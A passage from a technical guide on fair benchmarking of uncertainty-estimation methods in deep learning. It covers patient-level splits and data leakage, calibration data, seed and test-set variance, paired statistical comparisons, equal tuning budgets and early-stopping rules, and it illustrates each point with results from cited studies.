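A better test is whether using two estimates helps with a decision. The theorem on abstention implies that a method with good separate estimates could trade total loss against regret by changing the weights on them. Paplhám and colleagues gave each method the best weights for the test set and measured how far it was from the ideal trade-off, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is random. On the two datasets where loss and regret clearly differed, using both estimates reduced the typical method's distance by only 4% and 9% compared with its best single estimate. The remaining distances were 0.40 and 0.28.

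## Data splits, extra data and repeated runs

A retina dataset usually contains two photographs per patient, one of each eye. If a random 80% of the photographs go to training, about four in five of the test photographs come from patients whose other eye is in the training set, so the test doesn't measure performance on new patients. A fair comparison therefore splits by patient. It also uses the same split for every method and accounts for any labelled data that a method uses beyond the training set. Even then, scores vary with the training sample, the random seed and the choice of test images.

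### One split for every method

The experimenter should split the data by patient rather than by photograph into training, validation and test sets, plus a calibration set for fitting anything added after training, such as a temperature. Every method should use the same four sets. To test how the methods will perform at a new hospital, the experimenter should keep all of each hospital's photographs on the same side of the split.

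Splitting data by image instead of by scan volume or patient can raise scores substantially. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) found that it raised the average Matthews correlation (0 for chance, 1 for perfect classification) on cross-sectional scans of the retina by 0.08 on one dataset and 0.43 on another. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites earlier work on brain scans in which randomly assigning slices inflated test accuracy by 29 to 55%.

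Public benchmarks often have images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a collection of 3,064 brain-tumour slices from 233 patients, about 13 slices each. If a random 80% of slices go into training, the chance that a test slice from a patient with 13 slices has no other slice of that patient in training is $0.2^{12}$, or about four in a billion. For one benchmark built partly from this collection, the paper traced 201 of the 1,600 test images to their patients, and 192 of those had another slice of the same patient in training.

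It is harder to measure how much of the inflation comes from patient overlap. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compared a split by patient with a split by image on the same 3,064 slices, keeping the size and class balance of each fold equal. The two splits still put different images into training and testing, so the paper cautions that the gap isn't purely an effect of overlap. It also reports an experiment that addresses this by keeping the test slices fixed and changing only which patients supplied the training slices.

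Leakage probably helps some uncertainty methods more than others. A posterior network gives high evidence to images that resemble its training data, so a test set full of near-copies is a poor measure of its behaviour on new patients. Overlap between the training and calibration sets makes the fitted temperature too low, because the network is unusually accurate on near-copies of its training images. The network is then overconfident on new patients.

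### Methods that fit on held-out data

Among the nineteen methods that Mucsányi and colleagues compared, four need held-out data to build their uncertainty estimates:

| Method | What it fits on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one temperature |
| Last-layer Laplace | the width of the prior |
| DDU | one temperature (its feature densities come from the training set) |
| Mahalanobis detector | a small classifier that separates ordinary from OOD images |

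On ImageNet, temperature scaling and Laplace were about as good as the plain network at ranking errors, but had a much lower ECE. According to the paper, both methods used the validation set to improve their calibration. Most of the other methods used it only to choose settings and a checkpoint. Their higher ECE may therefore be due more to the missing calibration step than to the methods themselves.

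One remedy is to give every method the calibration set and fit a temperature for each. Another is to take a method's calibration data out of its own training set. Zhan and colleagues did this in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* for conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out cases. Conformal prediction reserved 20% of each training sample, so with 50 cases its network trained on 40 while the other methods trained on all 50. Its score therefore includes the effect of training on less data.

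Whether to give every method the same calibration set depends on the intended use. A hospital with spare labelled photographs can calibrate any method, so a shared set is the realistic test. If labels are so scarce that a developer would rather train on them, the labels a method uses for calibration should come out of its training data.

### OOD examples as extra data

The Mahalanobis detector gained the most from held-out data. It fits a normal distribution to each class's features at several layers of a trained network. For a new image, it measures the distance to the nearest class at each layer, relative to the spread of the features. A logistic regression combines these distances into one score, and fitting it requires a balanced mix of ordinary and OOD images.

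Mucsányi and colleagues fitted the detector's regression on ImageNet photographs distorted at severity two, and the detector scored highest in their OOD test at that severity. At severity three, the deep and shallow ensembles scored higher than the detector, and at severities four and five it fell below the plain network. Stronger distortions are easier to detect, so every method's score rose with severity, but the detector's rose less than the others', probably because its regression was fitted to milder distortions.

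DDU also relies on feature density but uses no OOD examples. It came last at severity two, with an OOD AUROC of 0.675. The extra data may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also differ in other ways, such as the number of layers they use. The detector's lead also shrank on CIFAR-10 as severity increased, but there the reason may be that its score neared the maximum before the other methods' scores did.

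The result at severity two is still useful to a developer who has examples of the exact fault to detect, such as a known camera defect. It provides little evidence about faults for which nobody has collected examples yet.

Prior networks train on OOD examples as well as ordinary images. Their target Dirichlet distribution has a large parameter for the correct class on ordinary images, and a parameter of 1 for every class on OOD images. Charpentier and colleagues trained such networks on handwritten digits. To compare them fairly with their posterior network, they used random noise as the OOD training examples instead of the OOD test images. They also trained a version that used pictures of clothing as its OOD examples, and tested all the networks on clothing and Japanese characters. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100, for the epistemic score.

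| Method | OOD examples in training | Detecting clothing | Detecting Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | random noise | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| Prior network | clothing | 100.0 | 78.1 |
| Posterior network | none | 97.2 | 94.6 |

The prior network trained on clothing would rank first in a benchmark that tested only on clothing, but it trails the posterior network by 16 points on Japanese characters. Random noise is still a poor substitute for real OOD images. Training on clothing instead of noise improved the detection of Japanese characters by 24 points, so a benchmark that allows only noise for training understates what a prior network can do for a developer who has some real OOD examples.

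The out-of-distribution (OOD) test images should come from a different source than any OOD images used in training or tuning. If some methods use OOD images, the experimenter should make the same images available for the others, at least for choosing between entropy, vacuity and other uncertainty scores.

### Three sources of noise

Even after the data are fixed, a score depends on the seed and on which cases happened to be in the training and test sets.

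In 2021, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* measured several such sources on five tasks by varying one of them 200 times while holding the rest fixed. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling the data. For classification, the variation from resampling was close to what a finite test set alone would produce. If a network has accuracy $a$ and the test set has $n$ independent images, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

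$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 0.90, this is 0.013 for 500 images and 0.003 for 10,000.

Differences in test accuracy between seeds can overstate differences in network quality. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found CIFAR-10 seeds whose test accuracies differed by 1.3 percentage points. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Jordan then split the test set in half to check whether high-scoring seeds produced better networks. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than the average run on the other. Their advantage on the first half came mostly from which borderline images they happened to classify correctly. Jordan estimated that the variance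 in true accuracy between runs was about a twentieth of the variance in measured accuracy.

Jordan's figures also imply that running more seeds can remove only part of the variation. For a single run on a random test set of 10,000 images, the formula above gives a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Luck on borderline images alone would give 0.145 points. Variances add, so the choice of test images contributes $\sqrt{0.23^2 - 0.145^2} \approx 0.18$ points, which remain even after averaging over many seeds.

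Some seeds did produce better networks than others when training was very short or unstable, or when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Jordan measured accuracy, not uncertainty, but the result on shifted data is a good reason to use several seeds for OOD scores.

Small test sets are a widespread problem in medical imaging. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a major conference in the field. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the lead was statistically significant. In the classification papers, the typical lead was 0.01 in accuracy and the typical test set had 500 images. For 86% of these papers, the team estimated a probability above 5% that the claimed lead was false. The estimate required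 an assumption about how often two models are right on the same images, because papers rarely report this. The conclusion held over a range of assumptions.

### Pairing

Much of this noise affects all methods in the same way. A difficult test set lowers every score, and an unlucky training sample hurts every network. If two methods run on the same splits, their scores $A$ and $B$ tend to rise and fall together, and the variance of the difference is

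$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the scores and $\rho$ is their correlation. With separate splits $\rho$ is zero. With shared splits it is usually positive, so the difference is less noisy.

Suppose two networks have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.91 on 500 images each. If they were tested on different images, the gap would have a standard deviation of 0.019. If they are tested on the same images, only the images on which exactly one network is right affect the gap. If only the better network is right on 15 images and only the other is right on 10, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{25}/500 = 0.010$. This is roughly half as large, but the gap of 0.01 is still only one standard deviation. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the gap would be nearly three standard deviations.

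Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a gain of 0.01 takes at least 4,000 images, eight times the typical 500. Methods on a shared backbone probably agree on more images than unrelated networks do, so comparing them may take somewhat fewer images.

For metrics without a simple formula, such as AUGRC, the experimenter can randomly resample the test set with replacement and recompute both scores each time. The experimenter should resample patients rather than photographs, because two eyes of the same person are not independent.

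*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends drawing a new data split and new seeds for each training run, then using the same ones for every method. Matching the initial weights may be pointless when architectures differ, but it does no harm. Ensemble results have to be counted differently, because training five networks gives five results for a plain network but only one for a five-member ensemble.

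### Six methods on fifty training samples

Zhan and colleagues studied how much the training sample matters when data are scarce. They compared a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, variational Bayesian weights, a deep ensemble and conformal prediction on five regression datasets, one of them synthetic. All six methods used the same small architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 units. For each training size, the team drew 50 random samples from a pool, trained every method on each sample, and computed the CRPS (lower is better) on one fixed test set.

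They then fitted a hierarchical model to the scores. For method $m$ on sample $i$, it is

$$y_{m,i} = \mu_m + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{m,i}$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the method's average score, $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the sample on all methods, and $\varepsilon_{m,i}$ is the remaining noise, with a separate standard deviation for each method. The term $\gamma_i$ represents the pairing. The model is "hierarchical" because the averages $\mu_m$ themselves come from a common distribution, which pulls poorly measured averages towards the others. Fitting it gives a probability that one method's true average is better than another's. For dropout against the ensemble, the probabilities that dropout is better are:

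| Training cases | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.014 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.945 | 1.00 | – |

On the Energy dataset, which concerns the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout is almost certainly better with 50 training cases and almost certainly worse with 200. A benchmark using only one of these sizes would have shown a clear winner. On the Concrete dataset, the comparison doesn't quite reach the 0.95 level even with 500 cases.

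These probabilities do not account for noise from the choice of test set, because all 50 training samples are scored on the same one. On Yacht, the test set has only 93 cases, and a different 93 might have changed the result. The training samples also overlap substantially when they are large compared with the pool. On Concrete, two samples of 500 from a pool of 721 have about 347 cases in common, so the 50 scores vary less than scores from entirely new data would.

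Some of the rankings may also reflect how the networks were trained, and a different training schedule might have favoured the ensemble. On Kin8nm, the ensemble's CRPS worsened from 0.466 with 100 cases to 0.537 with 500, although more data should help. On small samples, the plain network's predicted variance collapsed, so its 90% intervals contained almost none of the outcomes. An ensemble of similar networks could have the same problem.

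On the synthetic data with 30 cases, only 58% of SWAG runs converged, and the team excluded the rest from the scores. They report the convergence rates separately, which is essential because a developer with 30 cases would face failures too.

The study covers only regression with small networks, so its rankings may not carry over to image classifiers.

### How large a gap one run can detect

The probability of 1.000 on the synthetic data with 50 cases does not mean that a single new run would show dropout ahead. Dropout had an average CRPS of 0.192 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and the ensemble had 0.206 with a standard deviation of 0.017. The gap is 0.014. If the two scores were independent, the difference in one new run would have a standard deviation of

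$$\sqrt{0.015^2 + 0.017^2} = 0.023$$

Zhan and colleagues define the minimum detectable difference as the true gap at which a new run has an 80% chance of putting the better method ahead. For a normal distribution, this is 0.84 standard deviations, or about 0.019. The observed gap is smaller, so a new run would put dropout ahead only about 73% of the time. The average over 50 samples has a standard error of only about 0.003, which is why the order is clear under the model.

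The paper's own figures are a detectable difference of 0.021, a gap of 0.015 and a 72% chance of detection. (Its appendix gives the multiplier as 1.28, which corresponds to a 90% chance, but the figures in the main text fit 0.84.)

The standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 include noise from the training sample, which pairing removes. If the two methods' scores on the same sample had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference would fall from 0.023 to 0.010 and the detectable difference would fall to 0.009, well below the gap. A correlation of about 0.47 would lower the detectable difference to 0.014. The published detectable difference of 0.021 is no smaller than the value calculated for independent scores, so it seems to include little benefit from pairing.

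"Detectable" is also a lenient standard, because it only requires the better method to rank higher. Two identical methods would each rank higher half the time.

### How many runs a claim needs

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* had set a stricter standard five years earlier. With $k$ independent runs per method, it requires an observed gap of at least

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{k}}$$

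to keep false claims below 5%. With the standard deviations above, one run would need a gap of 0.037, and a gap of 0.014 would need eight runs. If pairing achieved a correlation of 0.8, two runs would be enough, provided the experimenter already knew the standard deviations. These figures apply to one pair of methods. Six methods make 15 pairs, so a comparison of all of them needs a stricter threshold.

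With enough runs, any difference becomes statistically significant, however small. The paper therefore also estimates how often one method beats the other in a single paired run, and accepts a lead if the confidence interval for this share lies above 0.5 and extends beyond 0.75. Dropout's lead on the synthetic data would pass, since a share of 0.73 over 50 runs has an interval from about 0.61 to 0.85. The ensemble's lead on Energy with 200 cases probably would not. The average scores were 0.090 and 0.095, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.010. If the paired scores were uncorrelated, the ensemble would win about 63% of runs, and the interval would just include 0.5. The ensemble's lead, which is the second half of the Energy reversal, is therefore fairly certain but too small to matter much to someone choosing a method.

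In the paper's simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and produced false positives about 10% of the time. The recommended test missed about 30% and produced false positives about 5% of the time. Detecting a true share of 0.75 with 95% probability takes 29 runs of each method, more than the five that many benchmarks use.

The choice of what to vary between runs matters as much as the number of runs. In one study, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were no more informative than about two fully independent runs. When the data split, data order and other random choices also varied, 100 runs were as informative as 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. These runs all used the same hyperparameters, so 100 of them took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070.

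Scores on new splits are not comparable with published results on an official test set. An experimenter can also report scores on the official split to allow that comparison, and rank the methods by their scores on the repeated splits.

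## Tuning budgets

Repeated runs with fixed settings measure how much a score varies. They can't correct for how extensively the experimenter searched for those settings, and a method that gets a longer search tends to score higher even if the method itself is no better than the others.

### How a longer search creates a winner

Suppose an experimenter tunes a network by random search, which means trying settings drawn at random and keeping those with the lowest validation loss. Suppose also that each trial's loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.30 and 0.50. The losses of $k$ trials split this range into $k+1$ gaps of the same average length, so the expected lowest loss is

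$$0.30 + \frac{0.20}{k+1}$$

This is 0.333 for 5 trials and 0.304 for 50. If a paper gives its own method 50 trials and the baseline 5, the expected gap is 0.029 even when the two methods are identical. The longer search also wins 91% of the time, because the best of all 55 trials is equally likely to be any of them, and 50 of the 55 belong to the longer search.

Increasing the tuning budget from 50 trials to 100 lowers the expected loss by only 0.002. Unequal budgets therefore distort a comparison most when one of them is very small, such as when a baseline runs once with settings from another paper.

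Some of the gap may disappear on the test set, because validation losses differ partly by luck. If luck accounts for half of their variance, roughly half of the gap, 0.015, will remain. New seeds or a larger test set won't remove this remainder, because it is a real difference between the two tuned networks, but it is not evidence that either method is better.

### Dropout trained for 40 epochs

*On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018) showed that several Bayesian methods gained a reputation for beating Monte Carlo dropout through comparisons with unequal training. The experiment was regression on small UCI datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units for most datasets. Some researchers trained every network for 40 epochs and compared training times as well as scores. Others trained until the networks converged. Either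 version is fair on its own, but later papers compared their converged networks with dropout scores from the 40-epoch version.

VMG, which models the uncertainty of a layer's weights jointly, was the only one of the four rivals compared directly with 40-epoch dropout. The papers on HS-BNN and PBP-MV, two other Bayesian neural networks, used VMG as their benchmark. The paper on SGHMC, which samples weights, compared it with older methods trained for 40 epochs.

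Mukhoti and colleagues trained dropout networks for 4,000 epochs, first with hyperparameters from Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. They then replaced Bayesian optimisation with a grid search over the dropout rate and the assumed precision of the data, using a fifth of the training data for validation. The table gives the test error (root mean squared error, lower is better) on five of the nine datasets.

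| Dataset | Dropout, 40 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs and grid search | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.08 |
| Boston | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.70 | 3.11 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 3.94 |

On Yacht, longer training produced nearly all of the improvement. On Energy, 3,960 extra epochs produced about half of it, and the grid search produced the rest.

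VMG had a lower error than 40-epoch dropout on seven of the nine datasets. Compared with tuned dropout, its error was lower on two, higher on four, and the same to two decimal places on three.

Other methods still beat dropout on some datasets. PBP-MV had the lowest error on Energy, Kin8nm, Power Plant and Protein, and VMG had the lowest on Boston. On log-likelihood, PBP-MV was best on the same four datasets, HS-BNN on Naval and one version of SGHMC on Yacht. The paper describes dropout as second only to PBP-MV on the datasets where dropout did not come first. This slightly overstates dropout's ranking, since VMG also beat it on Protein by both measures.

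Mukhoti and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning them. Dropout therefore got a new hyperparameter search, while the other methods kept whatever tuning they had originally received. The study shows that the earlier comparisons were unfair to dropout, but it doesn't settle which method is best after equal tuning.

### One hyperparameter, different rankings

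A single setting can still move a method far up or down a ranking. Paplhám and colleagues included Monte Carlo dropout twice in their comparison, with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows where each version ranked on the normalised regret area, which measures how well a method orders its own avoidable error. The last column gives the correlation between the rankings from different seeds.

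| Dataset | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.5 | Methods | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA-REAL (ages of faces) | 5th | 2nd | 14 | 0.92 |
| Treeversity#6 (trees) | 12th | 5th | 15 | 0.82 |
| Benthic (seabed images) | 5th | 11th | 15 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10th | 12th | 14 | 0.93 |
| QualityMRI (scan quality) | 8th | 2nd | 15 | 0.02 |

The six-place difference on QualityMRI could easily be chance, because the ranking there changes almost completely from seed to seed. The rankings on the tree and seabed datasets are fairly stable, and the better dropout rate differs between the two. A benchmark that included only one rate would have placed dropout near the top third on one of these datasets and near the bottom on the other.

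The dropout rate may not explain the whole difference. Outside APPA-REAL, the team made the 0.1 version by adding dropout before the last layer of an already trained network. On APPA-REAL, both versions were trained with dropout, so that is the cleanest of the five comparisons.

### What an equal search could mean

Wizgall and colleagues gave every method variant the same tuning budget of 30 trials under each of 312 conditions. They tuned 21 variants, made up of their 17 methods and a second version of four of them, which required 6,552 searches. In each search, they trained the candidates on 80% of one training sample and kept the one with the lowest NLL on the remaining 20%. They never used the evaluation inputs or the known true uncertainties for tuning. The searches took about 3,150 hours, compared with 2,850 hours for the final training runs.

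All ten seeds of a condition used the same winning settings, so an unlucky choice affects all ten runs and doesn't show up in the spread between seeds. The risk is greatest for the smallest dataset, where the settings were chosen from 30 candidates using about 67 held-out cases.

Every method got 30 trials, but the search was less thorough for methods with more settings. Bayesian linear regression had three settings to tune, while VLGP, a Gaussian process that also models how the noise varies, had thirteen. Suppose a fifth of each setting's range works well. If only one setting matters, 30 random trials will almost certainly include a good value. If three settings matter and all must be right at once, each trial has a 1 in 125 chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 30 trials is only 21%. Bayesian optimisation should do better than random trials, but more settings still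 make the search harder. Any handicap worked against VLGP, which was still one of the two best methods.

Trials also differ in compute, because each deep ensemble trial trained ten networks and each dropout trial trained one. DEUP, which trains a second network to predict the errors of the first, got another 30 trials for that second network.

An experimenter can instead give each method the same computing time, which is closer to the limit most developers face. One tree-based method in the study took a median of 24 minutes per final training run, so it could complete about five trials in two hours. A method that trains in two minutes could complete 60. With the uniform losses above, the expected lowest losses would be 0.333 and 0.303, respectively. A developer with only two hours would see the same gap, but it would mislead a developer with a week. A comparison with equal time should therefore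 state the time limit and the hardware.

Each prediction averaged at test time also takes computing time. Wizgall and colleagues estimate that random noise in a variance computed from 10 predictions limits its rank correlation with the truth to about 0.7, compared with 0.97 for 128 predictions. They used 128 passes for dropout and SWAG but 10 members for ensembles. This difference could explain some of the ensembles' apparent weakness at ranking epistemic uncertainty.

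An equal search space gives all methods the same candidate values for every setting they share. All neural networks in the study had the same ranges for seven settings, including a width of 32 to 512 units and a depth of one to four blocks. The search could therefore select a different backbone size for each method. This is reasonable for someone who can choose both the method and the backbone, but in a shared-backbone comparison the experimenter should fix the width and depth before the search begins.

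Settings specific to one method still need a search range, and extra trials cannot find a value outside it. The study searched dropout rates between 0.05 and 0.35, which excludes the rate of 0.5 that did better on the faces and trees. The study's tasks were different, so 0.5 might not have helped, but its search range was too narrow to test this.

A modified method also needs a new hyperparameter search. When Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalisation to eight neural methods, they retuned all eight, and did the same for a control with strong weight decay. If they had not retuned, a poor result could have come from settings that suited only the unmodified network.

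For image classifiers on one backbone, equal numbers of trials over a few settings per method seem the most practical rule, with the computing time reported alongside. If the trials are random, the experimenter can also show what a smaller budget would have achieved. With $n$ validation losses sorted from lowest to highest as $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the expected best of $k$ trials is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} v_i\,\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

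The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ trials in which $v_i$ is the lowest loss. For losses of 0.31, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.48, the expected lowest loss from two trials is 0.338. Plotting this value against $k$ for each method shows whether one method has the lowest expected loss at every budget or only after a long search. The formula does not apply to Bayesian optimisation, whose later trials depend on the earlier ones.

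### The metric that chooses the settings

Two experimenters with the same budget can still choose different networks if they select by different metrics. On the faces, selecting by average error would slightly favour dropout at 0.1 over dropout at 0.5 (5.88 years against 5.92). Selecting by uncertainty would favour 0.5, which had the better regret area and detected both kinds of OOD image better. These are test scores, so they illustrate the conflict but are not a basis for choosing the rate.

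NLL is a better selection metric for uncertainty methods than accuracy, which barely depends on the probabilities. However, NLL scores only the final distribution. Suppose two candidates predict the same mean and a total variance of 1.0, but one attributes 0.9 of the variance to noise and 0.1 to lack of knowledge, while the other attributes half to each. Their NLL is identical, so the search used by Wizgall and colleagues could not favour the better split. Selecting by the known true uncertainties would have solved this, but it would have used information that is unavailable in practice.

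An uncertainty metric is suitable for selection if it matches the intended use and accounts for accuracy. AUGRC does both for a clinic that plans to refer uncertain photographs, whereas failure AUROC leaves out accuracy. For a general comparison, NLL is better, computed after temperature scaling if the networks will be scaled in use.

All of a method's reported scores should come from one choice of settings, whatever metric is used to choose them. If an experimenter picks one dropout rate for the NLL column and another for the OOD column, the row combines scores from two different networks. Experimenters also have to state the selection metric. Mukhoti and colleagues write only that they chose the settings by validation performance, which could mean either error or log-likelihood.

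### Choosing settings on the OOD test

Many datasets come with a validation set of ordinary images but no OOD images for tuning, so researchers are tempted to try several settings on the OOD test set and report the best one.

The results of Paplhám and colleagues can be used to estimate the effect of choosing a setting by its test scores, although they did not do this themselves. Across their eight smaller image datasets, dropout had an average OOD AUROC of 0.666 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.680 at a rate of 0.5. The better rate varied by dataset. On the pig images, 0.1 scored 0.592 and 0.5 scored 0.414, while on Treeversity#6 the scores were 0.845 and 0.901. Choosing the better rate for each dataset by test score would raise dropout's average to 0.707, above SWAG's 0.690, after trying only two values of one setting.

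Part of this gain may arise because one rate really is better on a given dataset. But a developer without examples of the unfamiliar images can't know which rate to pick, so 0.707 is higher than what dropout would achieve for them.

A longer search also gives a method more chances to score well by luck. On CIFAR-10, the OOD AUROC for very different images typically had a standard deviation of 0.008 between seeds. If the scores of 20 equally good settings varied by this much, the highest would still be about 0.015 above average.

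Choosing settings on ordinary validation data, or on a separate set of OOD images shared by all methods, avoids leaking OOD test data into tuning. The same restriction applies to choosing the training epoch.

### The case for published defaults

Some benchmarks skip tuning and use the settings that a method's developers published, which saves a lot of computing. For Wizgall and colleagues, tuning took more than half of the total hours. Paplhám and colleagues mostly used the settings and CIFAR-10 checkpoints of an existing library, but still had to train about 1,000 networks for their main tests and 22,000 more for active learning. A 30-trial search for each would have multiplied the computing required. Using published settings also leaves an experimenter less room to favour one method, and the results show what a user gets from installing the software and changing nothing.

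Tuning does not guarantee a better result. The comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues includes two versions of SGHMC, one tuned for each dataset and one that adapts its scale during sampling. The tuned version had the worse log-likelihood on three of the four datasets that have results for both versions.

However, published defaults also come from a search, usually on the dataset the method's developers cared about. A method tuned on CIFAR-10 therefore has an advantage in a CIFAR-10 benchmark over one developed on tabular data, and using defaults hides this difference in tuning budgets without removing it.

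Defaults can also fail completely on a new task. When Paplhám and colleagues trained evidential networks to predict a distribution over 101 ages, every positive weight on the KL penalty made the network predict all ages as equally likely. They removed the penalty for this task and for the eight smaller image datasets. If they had kept a standard weight, the method would have seemed unable to learn anything about faces, even though the failure came from one term of its loss.

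Less obvious failures are harder to interpret. On the same faces, the team used essentially one training recipe for all fourteen methods. Twelve had an average error between 5.84 and 6.18 years, while the posterior network's was 8.27. The method may be poorly suited to this task, or it may have needed a different learning rate or a wider latent vector. Only a separate search could show which.

If there is enough compute, the experimenter can report each method's score with its default settings and again after a hyperparameter search of the same size for every method. A method that does well only after the search may still be worth using, and a developer can compare its two scores to see how much tuning would help.

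## Early stopping

The number of training epochs is another setting, and it takes the least compute to search because one run covers every candidate value. In early stopping, the experimenter ends training when a score on the validation set stops improving. The score fluctuates, so the experimenter also sets a patience, the number of epochs to wait for a new best value. With a patience of 10 and a best score at epoch 34, training ends at epoch 44 and the experimenter restores the weights from epoch 34. Alternatively, the experimenter can use checkpoint selection, training for a fixed number of epochs, saving the weights along the way and keeping the best checkpoint.

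A patience rule can miss late improvements. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cutting the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250. Test error and log loss both dropped immediately. A run that stopped on a plateau at epoch 200 would have missed this drop. Checkpoint selection takes more compute but avoids this problem, so it is the safer choice for a comparison.

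### Why log loss rises while accuracy improves

After that drop, the log loss of the ResNet rose again, while its test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, explain how this can happen in a linear classifier. Suppose training has reached the point where every training case is on the correct side of the decision boundary. Doubling all the weights then doubles every logit, which changes no predicted class but lowers the loss on every training case. No finite set of weights minimises the loss, so training keeps enlarging them. After $t$ steps the weights are

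$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ gives the boundary with the largest margin, the distance to the nearest training cases, and $\rho(t)$ becomes negligible by comparison. The direction of the weights, which alone determines the predicted classes, slowly approaches that of $\hat w$. This often reduces the error on new cases, but the loss on any validation case that $\hat w$ misclassifies grows roughly in proportion to $\ln t$.

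For example, a model might classify nine of ten validation eyes correctly, each with a logit of 3 in favour of the correct class, and misclassify the tenth with a logit of 1 in favour of the wrong class. The average log loss is 0.175. Doubling the weights lowers the loss by 0.05 on each correctly classified eye but raises it by 0.81 on the misclassified one, so the average rises to 0.215 while accuracy stays at 90%.

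The proof covers linear classifiers and some restricted cases in which only one layer of a network is trained. Soudry and colleagues also trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, and it behaved in the same way:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training error | Validation log loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
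| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

They advise stopping on validation error instead of validation loss, which suits someone who needs only the predicted class. A clinic that acts on the predicted probabilities would be worse off with the resulting network unless it recalibrated those probabilities.

### Calibration and refinement have different best epochs

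Log loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and only the first can be removed by recalibration. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues tracked both during training and found that they reach their minima at different epochs. An invented case shows the consequence:

| Epoch | Refinement error | Calibration error | Validation log loss | Log loss after perfect recalibration |
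|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

An experimenter who selects by validation loss keeps epoch 20, which is the right choice if the clinic can't recalibrate the network. If the clinic will recalibrate it, epoch 60 is better by 0.05 when recalibration is perfect, and stays better as long as recalibration removes more than half of its calibration error.

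Berta and colleagues therefore propose selecting the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. After each epoch, their software fits a temperature to the validation predictions and records the resulting loss. Fitting and scoring on the same validation set could make the loss look too low, but in their tabular experiments, a five-fold version that scored each fold with a temperature fitted on the other four worked no better.

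### Results on images and tables

To test the rule, the team trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They ran each combination ten times and held out 10% of the training images for validation. The table shows the average test log loss after temperature scaling for three ways of selecting the checkpoint.

| Network and dataset | By log loss | By accuracy | By log loss after scaling |
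|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

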